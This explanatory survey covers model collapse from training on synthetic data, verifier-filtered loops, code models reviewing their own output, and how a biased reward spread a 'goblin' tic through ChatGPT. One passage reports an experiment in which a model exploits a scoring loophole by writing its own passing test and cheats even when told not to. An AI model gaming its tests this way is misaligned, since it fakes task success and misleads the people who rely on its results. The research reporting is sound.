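Most of this research follows one model that learns from itself, but web text comes from many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) treat the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. By their definition, a model collapses if its error, divided by the error it would have with an equal amount of real data, grows without limit.

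Whether a model collapses depends on all the sources its training data can be traced back to. If model C trains only on its own output, its error keeps growing. A model D that trains on real data mixed with a fixed share of C's output also collapses, even if 99 per cent of D's data is real. The same happens if C instead belongs to a group of models that train only on one another. But a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if every chain of sources behind it leads back to real data or to a model that no longer changes.

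Adding one arrow can change the result for the whole network. In another example, a model that is never retrained supplies data, directly or indirectly, to four others, and none of them collapses. If that first model starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them also receives real data.

These long-run results may take a very long time to appear. If C supplies 1 per cent of D's data, about 1 per cent of C's error passes to D, or one ten-thousandth of C's squared error. Under replacement, C's expected squared error grows by about $\sigma_0^2/n$ per generation. If both models train on $n$ examples, the error passed to D would therefore take about 10,000 generations to equal D's own sampling error. The theorem also assumes that D keeps using C's output in every generation, but D's developer would probably notice that C had become useless and drop it long before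 then.

### The lasting cost of a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result but gives the figure as 0.1 per cent. In the theory, any fixed share above zero can have this effect, but the size of the share determines how strong the effect is.

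Their analysis uses linear regression, with real and synthetic data that follow slightly different rules. With enough data, the fitted model settles on a weighted average of the two rules. If a share $p$ of the data is synthetic and its answers are off by $d$, the model's answers are off by $pd$, which gives a squared error of

$$p^2d^2.$$

More data cannot reduce this error as long as $p$ and $d$ stay the same. Suppose that synthetic travel times are 60 seconds too long. If they make up 10 per cent of the data, the estimated average is 6 seconds too long, and if they make up 1 per cent, it is 0.6 seconds too long. With a standard deviation of one minute, the sampling error of an average of 10,000 trips is also about 0.6 seconds, so with 1 per cent synthetic data, collecting more than 10,000 trips in the same proportions brings little improvement. An error this small might not matter to a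 city's traffic department, but it might matter to a developer who spends heavily on very large datasets for small improvements.

Giving the synthetic data less weight lowers this limit but does not remove it unless the weight falls to zero. According to the theory, larger models can make the problem worse until they have about as many parameters as there are training examples. Beyond that, making the model larger may reduce the damage but does not eliminate it.

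This result and Turgeman and Tirer's proof that a model can learn the truth even when most of its new data is synthetic can both be true, because the two analyses treat the gap $d$ differently. In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, the model that generates the data keeps improving as real data arrive, so $d$ shrinks to zero, whereas in the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, $d$ stays fixed however much data the developer collects. The result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues can also be true, because they studied whether the error keeps growing over the generations, and a dataset can have a lasting error that never grows.

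How the text is generated partly determines which assumption is more realistic. Sampling errors shrink as datasets grow, but a generator that always overuses common phrases creates a gap that more data will not close. A fixed gap might also explain why Turgeman and Tirer's image generator stopped improving when a high share of its training data was synthetic.

The gap can be harmless in practice. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The models had up to three billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data sizes, when a third of the data consisted of web pages rewritten by another model, training reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary web pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no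 such speedup.

Newly written "textbooks" were less reliable. When they made up a third of the data, models overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but when they made up two-thirds, models did worse than with web text alone. Kang and colleagues see patterns in these results that fit predictions of model collapse. Rewritten pages may have done better because each one kept much of the content of a real page. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it does not show what would happen if later models trained on these models' output.

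*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a theoretical study of language models, also finds that the amount of synthetic text matters. In its analysis, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and developers who mix in real data must still limit the amount of synthetic data to keep the model close to the original distribution.

### Are the catastrophic scenarios realistic?

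Schaeffer and colleagues argue that predictions that future models will become useless are based mostly on unrealistic experiments. Three of the four researchers also worked on *Collapse or Thrive?*, so they are partly defending their own findings. They list five conditions that they think describe how leading companies pretrain models (the initial training on very large datasets): computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, and the share of real data falls.

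The claim about accumulation is well founded, because the leading companies already hold large collections of text from before machine writing became common. But outside language-model pretraining, developers routinely discard old data. The online shop kept only 30 days of records, and PredPol also used a limited window. Archives also become outdated. A collection from 2022 can keep a model from forgetting older facts and phrases, but it has no information about later events.

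Meta increased its training data from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to two trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this growth must end, and cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens in total. Two more increases as large as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would nearly reach that figure. After that, developers might have to work closer to a fixed budget, for which *Collapse or Thrive?* found a slow decline.

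Computing power is also growing, but that alone does not solve the problem. Extra computation cannot recover a rare case that is missing from the data, and Dohmatob and colleagues' theory suggests that the same share of synthetic data can sometimes harm larger models more.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Newer models generally write better text than older ones. FineWeb-Edu's filter improved test scores, but it also favoured machine-rewritten pages. A filter that raises average quality may still thin the tail of the data by removing unusual dialects or subjects.

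Schaeffer and colleagues recognise that the falling share of real data makes the outlook worse. They cite a 2024 estimate that ChatGPT alone produced one word for every thousand produced by people, and consider it unclear whether the real share will approach zero. The error can remain bounded even if it does, but Turgeman and Tirer's results suggest that learning would slow down once more than half of the new data is synthetic.

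Schaeffer and colleagues also note that total collapse could take an extremely long time. When sampling is the only source of error, the number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. For datasets the size of those used to train language models, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But this calculation leaves out errors from the training procedure and the choice of generation method, and OPT-125m deteriorated within nine generations. A large dataset also does little to keep a word that appears in it only once from disappearing.

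These points support Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast that error will not grow catastrophically for developers who keep their real data and continue to add more. Schaeffer and colleagues are much less confident about rare cases. They expect models to lose some of these, along with some distinct groups of cases, but cannot say how many or how quickly, and they warn that minority groups may bear much of the harm. Most experiments on accumulation measured average loss, which can stay flat while rare cases disappear. They knew of no work that connected the loss of rare cases to the way synthetic data builds up.

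## Machine-made training data that is checked before use

In the accumulation experiments, every generated story went into the next training set, however bad it was. Developers who set out to make training data choose which model writes it and often discard part of the output. Either choice can add information that the new model would otherwise lack, so training on machine-made text can also improve a model.

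### What a teacher passes on

In teacher-student training, also called distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in effect the teachers of the small models trained on TinyStories. A teacher's output carries some of what it learned from data the student has never seen. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) cites Magicoder as an example. A GPT model wrote programming problems based on snippets of real code, and a student with seven billion parameters then scored 70.7 per cent on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems.

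Models can also end up training on one another's output by accident, through the web. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied developers who each hold some private data and update their models on a mixture of their original data and new text from all the models. A model can learn concepts missing from its own data this way, but the models also become more alike.

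Suppose a travel time is three minutes in developer A's data and five in developer B's. Each update gives equal weight to the developer's original data and to the pooled output of both models. The pooled output averages four minutes, so A's estimate moves to 3.5 and B's to 4.5, and further updates leave them there. Both models have improved if the true time is four minutes, but A's has got worse if it is three, because a model trained on another model's output learns its mistakes along with its knowledge.

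### One cycle with unit tests

A verifier can add information even if it can't write a good answer itself. *Beyond Model Collapse* starts from the observation that telling good examples from bad ones is easier than producing good ones, for both people and machines. Code is a convenient case because a program can check it. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with a known answer. For a function that finds the median of a list, one test might check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2.

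A training cycle then has four steps:

1. Generate: the model writes, say, 100 programs for the task.
2. Test: a separate program runs each of them on the test inputs.
3. Keep: only the programs that pass every test stay in the dataset.
4. Retrain: the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept programs and starts again.

Suppose the model is right 60 per cent of the time. The tests pass 95 per cent of the right programs, since a few run out of time, and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so 57 out of 61, or about 93 per cent, of what the developer keeps is right. In terms of odds, the tests have multiplied the ratio of right to wrong programs by 9.5:

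$$\frac{60}{40}\times\frac{95}{10} = 14.25.$$

If the next model reproduced this mixture exactly, a second cycle would multiply the ratio by 9.5 again, and more than 99 per cent of the kept programs would be correct.

The improvement depends entirely on how much more often right programs pass than wrong ones. A developer might have measured the 10 per cent on mistakes by many different programmers, while the model tends to repeat particular mistakes. For example, the median of a list with an even number of values is the average of the middle two, but suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong programs return the higher one. If every test uses a list of odd length, these programs pass as often as the right ones.

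| Programs | Generated | Kept, if tests catch 90% of every mistake | Kept, if tests use only odd-length lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong for even-length lists | 30 | 3 | 28.5 |
| Wrong in other ways | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Share right | 60% | 93% | 66% |

Further cycles remove the other mistakes but leave one program with the median mistake for every two correct ones, so that mistake has a loop gain of one. The outcome could be worse if the same model also wrote the tests and listed the upper value as the correct answer, because the tests would then reject correct programs and pass incorrect ones.

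Widely used tests also miss mistakes. HumanEval has seven to nine tests for each problem, and a stricter version called HumanEval+ adds many more. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, 45.1 per cent of its programs passed the original tests but only 37.2 per cent passed the stricter ones. The original tests accepted about 13 per cent of the programs that the stricter version rejected. For SantaCoder, a weaker model, the figure was about 2 per cent, so the same tests can miss a larger share of faulty programs when the model that wrote them is stronger.

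### Code models that review their own code

AI coding tools now write programs that end up in public repositories, where developers collect training data. Other AI tools review some of that code before it goes in. Song and colleagues wanted to know what happens over several generations when a model reviews its own code.

They used four open models with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a check selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared five arrangements:

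- No check at all.
- A compile check, which accepts a program if Python can compile it.
- A check on form, which requires at least 50 tokens and limits repetition.
- A predictability check. The model writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter with the lowest perplexity, measured by the model itself.
- A self-rating. The model again writes 20,000 programs, and the researchers keep the quarter for which it gives the word "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

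The compile and form checks stay the same as the model changes, but the last two checks change with it. The next table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests, first on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, a set of simpler Python tasks.

| Model | Before | No check | Compile | Form | Predictability | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17 / 29 | 7 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 6 / 7 | 6 / 3 | 10 / 6 |
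| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27 / 49 | 10 / 17 | 9 / 7 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 11 | 12 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37 / 58 | 4 / 8 | 10 / 13 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 7 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 29 / 39 | 13 / 21 | 17 / 9 | 11 / 13 | 13 / 17 | 16 / 15 |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every arrangement. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 24 per cent to almost zero. No check was consistently best. Self-rating gave the highest final score on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, two models did best with no check.

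In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90 per cent of the programs that passed the compile check counted as runnable, compared with 33 per cent without a check and 32 per cent with self-rating. But the measure seems lenient. In a breakdown of 500 programs from another compile-checked run, only 11 per cent ran without any error. Another 78 per cent stopped because a library was missing, and the share of runnable programs reaches a similar figure, 89 per cent, only if these are included.

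Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but their theory supports this better than their experiment does. They prove that if a reviewer is equally likely to accept any code the model tends to write, training on the accepted code is identical to training with no check. Here the ratio of 95 to 10 becomes one. They say that self-rating reached this point, with scores rising as the code got worse. The published pass rates cannot confirm this, because they always kept the top quarter when using self-rating. For the predictability check, the pass rate rose from about 17 to 24 per cent in SantaCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, but stayed at 24 per cent in StarCoder2, which also declined.

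The outside checks were also weak because neither tested whether a program solved its task. A program that returns the wrong median, for example, can still compile. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a cycle that uses unit tests.

Random variation between runs makes the comparison harder still. In one test with Qwen2.5-Coder, the researchers reversed some of the compile check's decisions. With no reversals, the model kept 23 per cent of its original HumanEval score after five rounds. With 5 per cent of decisions reversed it kept 4 per cent, but with 20 per cent reversed it kept 26 per cent. Making the check less accurate should not improve the model, so differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

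Much of the damage came in the first round, when Qwen2.5-Coder's score on MBPP+ dropped from 58 per cent to 27 per cent without a check and to 4.5 per cent with the compile check. Training for several thousand steps on only 5,000 programs might harm a model even if people had written the programs. The experiment had no comparison with human-written code, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from using synthetic data. Adding 250 fresh verified examples, about 5 per cent of the data, did not help in the one run where it was tried.

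### When a model can check itself

A theorem in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Shi Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this result. The paper first proves that error grows exponentially over generations unless training includes enough real data. It then adds a filter that uses the model's own confidence scores, with no outside check, and derives limits on the error for a finite sample, which show that this filter alone can prevent collapse even if all the training data are synthetic.

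The theorem assumes that the model can score each output and that training uses only the outputs that pass. Filtering helps only if good outputs also score higher than bad ones, at least on average. Otherwise the result about uniform acceptance applies and the filter does not help. The guarantee depends on this condition, so the decline of the four code models does not refute it. The predictability check filtered outputs by confidence, but a small model may be as confident about its most common mistakes as about correct code.

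Later work by some of the same researchers suggests the same. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from their own ratings and finds that the result of a single update depends critically on how good the model was at the start. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how such methods stall in practice, with the verifier's scores rising while accuracy does not. It adds that models lack a training signal for catching their own errors.

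Song and colleagues also calculate how closely an AI reviewer must match an outside check. Suppose the outside check accepts at least a share $z$ of the generated programs, and the AI's probability of acceptance never differs from the outside check's by more than $\varepsilon$. The two resulting training distributions then differ by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{z-\varepsilon},$$

on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z = 0.5$, the limit is 0.22, which means that at most 11 per cent of the training data would be different. If the model deteriorates until the outside check accepts only 10 per cent of its programs, the limit reaches 2 and guarantees nothing. The same reviewer error matters more once good programs are rare.

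An outside verifier is easier to analyse because it does not change with the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a theoretical paper on linear regression, finds that retraining does not cause collapse if a person or a better model filters the synthetic data. But over many rounds, the estimate moves to the value built into the verifier, which may not be the true one, according to a summary of the paper.

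For example, suppose trips take four minutes on average, with a standard deviation fixed at one minute, and a verifier accepts any time within one minute of 4.5. A model that starts with an estimate of six minutes improves in the first round, because its accepted times average 4.9 minutes. A model that starts at the correct four minutes gets worse, because its accepted times average 4.36 minutes, and after three rounds its estimate is 4.49. Near 4.5, the loop gain is about 0.29, meaning each round leaves about 29% of the remaining gap, so both models soon get very close to 4.5 minutes.

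A more tolerant verifier has less effect in either direction. If it accepts anything within three minutes of 4.5, each round closes only about 3 per cent of the gap. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this by varying the verifier's tolerance relative to the model's initial error.

A developer can also train the verifier. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on samples that a machine had labelled good or bad. They report that it prevented collapse in simple simulated distributions without needing larger samples in each generation. The network pulls the estimate towards the one obtained from the samples labelled good, so the method can only be as accurate as those labels.

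### Synthetic text on a large scale

Companies now use synthetic text in the initial training of large models, and most of it is made by having a model rewrite existing pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says a data company, DatologyAI, generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens for the project. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, one trillion were multilingual and 800 billion were code. The project's largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion.

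Controlled studies are better evidence on whether such data help, because they change only the mixture. Kang and colleagues, whose models learned faster when a third of their data was rephrased, also searched for the best proportion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) trained models on mixtures containing 10 to 90 per cent rephrased text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) mixed real documents with synthesised ones at a scale of a trillion tokens.

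| Study | Synthetic text | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rephrased web pages | about 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Pages rewritten as questions and answers | about 50%, falling towards 30% for larger models and datasets |
| Kang and colleagues | Newly written textbooks | often under 5% for smaller models and datasets |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Rephrased web pages | 60 to 80% |
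| *Continually self-improving AI*, 3 billion parameters | Synthesised documents | about 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI*, 6 billion parameters | Synthesised documents | about 25% |

The best share of synthetic text differs between studies partly because they measure success differently. Kang and colleagues looked for the lowest loss on held-out text, whereas *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* used benchmark scores. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 13.8 without synthetic text and 16.8 with the best mixture. Every mixture beat the baseline, and runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point. In one experiment in *Continually self-improving AI*, perplexity kept improving as the researchers added synthetic text, but most question-answering scores peaked and then fell. The 25 per cent for the larger model was also the highest share they tried,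 so the best share could be higher.

*Continually self-improving AI* suggests why a mixture of real and synthetic text works best. Real text is higher in quality and worth repeating, but the model learns less from each repetition, so eventually a new synthetic document is more useful than another pass through a real one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* concludes that original web pages remain essential for common-sense reasoning and variety of language.

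*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a synthetic dataset that is built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and uses no web text directly. Its developers report that models trained on SYNTH had the best factual accuracy for their size, with between a tenth and less than a hundredth as many training tokens as the models they were compared with. One of the SYNTH models declined to answer 67 per cent of questions about people and things outside the source articles, compared with 7 per cent for a similar model trained on web pages. Declining to answer instead of guessing is useful in a small model, but the result also shows how much the choice of articles limits what the model can learn.

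These results also come from a single round of training, so they cannot show whether the benefit would last over several generations.

### What a check leaves out

A verifier checks whether each answer is correct, so a dataset of verified answers can still leave out some correct ones. Suppose one correct program in ten uses an unusual method. If the developer keeps five correct programs at random for each task, all five will use common methods 59 per cent of the time. Even a perfect test would not prevent this, because all five programs are correct.

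An imperfect test can make the loss of unusual methods systematic. For example, correct programs that use an unusual method may run slowly, so that only half finish in time, while 95 per cent of other correct programs pass. The unusual method's share would then fall from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent after one cycle and below 0.5 per cent after five, even though the share of correct answers can keep rising.

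The examples used to build the verifier can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that each see only a small and unrepresentative part of the data. A verifier based on one hospital's patients, though meant to prevent collapse, may reject realistic records of the kinds of patients who are common elsewhere.

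A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through data that a verifier would have no reason to reject. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire its teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data if the two share a base model. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes gave answers that showed a fondness for cats. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only added parameters, so the effect may not occur with every kind of training.

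Many kinds of text, such as history essays and advice, cannot be checked against a known answer the way a unit test checks code, so developers often use another language model as the judge, as Hugging Face did to rate web pages. Song and colleagues cite earlier findings that such judges rate text like their own more highly and that their ratings depend on how the developer sets up the evaluation. If training rewards whatever the judge rates highly, a harmless quirk can become more common with each generation, as happened in a commercial model trained with a biased reward. A second judge may not help much, because two models trained on much the same web pages may well share the same biases.

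## How goblins spread through ChatGPT's training data

In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT began calling all sorts of things goblins. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Most of the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), which traces the habit to a biased score used in training and suggests that reusing model outputs as training data strengthened it.

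In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, people or software score the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and developers can take some of these from a model's own output.

### From a complaint to a word count

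After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

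The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis covered where they appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with its own system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should use playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

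Other personalities had changed too. PC Gamer reports OpenAI's figures for the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. In the blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea finds this argument reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture still supplies the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible, since people online were already fond of goblins and a reward could have made a word the model had learned from them far more common.

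### A reward that favoured creatures

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers containing these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. If the words did not affect the reward, the figure should be around half.

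The percentage is a share of datasets, so it does not show how strong the preference was. It also does not prove that the words themselves raised the scores. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To test this, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scored them again. The habit could spread either way, because reinforcement learning can make any feature more common if it regularly accompanies a high score.

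Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked the answers, but OpenAI's account does not specify whether people or a model gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

### How the habit reached other answers

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers given with the Nerdy prompt, but when it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.4 per thousand other answers, quadrupling but remaining rare. The similar rise is OpenAI's most direct evidence that training for one personality changed the others.

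The figures for released models are much less even, with a rise of 3,881 per cent for Nerdy and only 64 per cent for Default. They compare two finished products, while the other figures follow a model through training, so the two sets need not agree. OpenAI does not discuss the difference in its text.

Independent experiments support the idea that a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. A loophole in the scoring let the model earn full marks by writing its own test, as long as the test ran without an error. During training, the system prompt described an expert Python programmer. The trained model cheated on 50 per cent of problems with that prompt and on 42 to 55 per cent with three others, one of which forbade cheating.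 Nobody had trained the model to imitate its own answers, so reinforcement learning alone can carry a behaviour from one prompt to another.

Zhao and colleagues also taught small models to mention goblins, this time by supervised fine-tuning. They told a model to include the word in its answers to thousands of ordinary questions, then trained on those answers under various system prompts. When they used a sentence from OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the trained models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under others. The result changed if the model had first been trained on goblin answers without a system prompt. The table gives averages for three system prompts.

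| Goblin training | Mentions with the chosen prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40% | 46% |
| With the chosen prompt | 64% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the chosen prompt | 73% | 68% |

Training with a particular prompt barely affected answers to other prompts when done on its own, but after the earlier training it raised the goblin rate in those answers from 46 to 68 per cent. The models in the last row also saw more goblin text in total, which may explain some of the increase, but adding more text under that prompt alone would probably not have had the same effect.

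This suggests one way reused outputs could have contributed to the goblin habit at OpenAI. If Nerdy answers went into the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned to mention goblins by default, and later training on the Nerdy personality might have spread the habit more widely. OpenAI does not disclose which prompts accompanied the reused answers. The experiment used far smaller models than OpenAI's and much heavier exposure, with a goblin in every training answer.

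### What the reuse of outputs added

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence that OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | The company designed the reward to do this |
| Some high-scoring answers contain creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| The model uses the words more often during training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt |
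| Model outputs become fine-tuning examples | A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with the words, but the text gives no number |
| The model becomes still more likely to use the words | Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, but for reasons OpenAI did not separate |

An invented example shows how the last two steps could magnify a small bias. Suppose one answer in a hundred mentions a goblin, and a biased reward makes these answers 1.5 times as likely as others to become examples for the next model. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its examples, the ratio of goblin answers to other answers grows by half in every generation. After five generations it is

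$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.5^5 \approx 0.077,$$

which means that about 7 per cent of answers mention a goblin. While the word is rare, the loop gain is close to 1.5. If the developer then corrects the reward but keeps using the model's outputs as examples, the share stays at about 7 per cent, because every generation copies the previous one.

Goblin mentions could have risen just as fast without any reuse if each new model had more training with the biased reward. In that case, correcting the reward would bring the next model back to 1 per cent. The two explanations lead to different predictions only if the developer corrects the reward and leaves the reused examples in place. OpenAI changed both the reward and the examples, which was a reasonable way to reduce goblin mentions but makes it harder to tell from the next model how much each contributed.

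GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit clearly no longer depended on users choosing the Nerdy prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. This does not settle the question either, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the biased reward and the reused examples may both have affected it. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model with the same rewards, remove the creature examples from the fine-tuning data of only one, and compare how often each mentions goblins.

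### Why ordinary tests missed it

OpenAI notes that a bug usually shows up as a sharp drop in a test score or a spike in a training measurement. A stray mention of a goblin causes neither. Most tests of language models check whether an answer is correct, and an explanation of how to clean an oven can be correct whether or not it mentions a goblin. The reward that might have penalised an annoying style gave answers with goblins higher scores, so training would have seemed to go well to anyone watching that score.

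Small tests can also miss changes in rare events. Suppose that one answer in a thousand mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175 per cent would then add fewer than two mentions to a test with a thousand answers, which could easily be chance. In ten million real conversations, the same rise would take the count from 10,000 to 27,500. A daily comparison like the one in the online shop, with a threshold of one percentage point, would also miss the rise, because the share of answers with the word would grow by less than 0.2 points. To detect it, someone had to count that particular word and look at the relative change.

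The habit was hard to provoke on purpose. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking five GPT models, ten times each, to name a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time. When the models were invited to talk about fantasy and adventure, goblins appeared in only two of 50 answers, neither of them from GPT-5.5. The writer took these results as evidence against a training artefact, then added a correction when OpenAI's explanation appeared. The models tended to use goblins as metaphors in longer exchanges about other subjects, and direct questions about creatures did not recreate those conditions.

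Records of ordinary use were more informative. The post quotes Arena, a site where people compare language models. Arena plotted how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its traffic and confirmed the pattern. OpenAI's first clues were complaints from users and reports from employees, who noticed the habit because "goblin" is an odd word to find in, for example, advice about ovens. They would have been much less likely to notice a model slightly overusing a common word or agreeing slightly too often.

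### What the fixes did

Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The drop did not require any change to the model. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, but the model's tendency to mention goblins in other styles would have remained.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures to address the source of the bias, and filtered out training data containing creature words to address what earlier models had already passed on. Filtering by word is crude, however. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, which a search for "goblin" would have missed, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Adding more words to the filter can catch more of these habits, but it can also delete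 fairy tales and advice about pigeons. The April report came too early to include results from a model trained after both changes.

OpenAI could not make these changes in time for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to the prompt used in Codex. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted its opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction makes an exception when they are clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in the prompt. It suppresses the words without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. The habit was visible on Arena because its traffic had no such instruction.

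Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit taught under one prompt from spreading to others, by adding a penalty during training when the model's answers without a system prompt move away from those it gave before training. They taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing in answers written by the original model worked about as well, so synthetic data can limit a habit if the model that produced the data did not have it. A developer needs a copy of the model from before the habit began, which is difficult to identify if nobody knows exactly when that was, as OpenAI concedes is the case with the goblins.

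### Was it model collapse?

A summary of Pivot to AI's podcast episode *OpenAI GPT 5.5 goes Goblin Mode* (2026) describes the habit as a potential sign of model collapse. By OpenAI's account, a model's outputs carried a distortion into later training data, which fits the broadest definitions of the term. If goblins also displaced other metaphors, the model's language would have become less varied, but OpenAI has not published a measurement of that.

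The mechanism was different, however. Rare cases disappeared in the experiments with OPT-125m and the fitted bell curves, whereas here a rare metaphor became common. A biased reward would be expected to increase mentions of goblins in one version after another, but random sampling would not. OpenAI's report also gives no sign that GPT-5.5 had become worse at its tasks, as a collapsing model would under the definitions based on error.

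The difference affects how much real data would help. A tenth, the share in the milder OPT-125m experiment, would not be enough to stop the habit from growing in the invented example, where the loop gain is 1.5. If people wrote a tenth of the fine-tuning examples and never mentioned goblins, the gain would fall only to 1.35. They would have to write more than a third of the examples to bring it below one, whereas an unbiased reward would stop the growth without any human-written examples.

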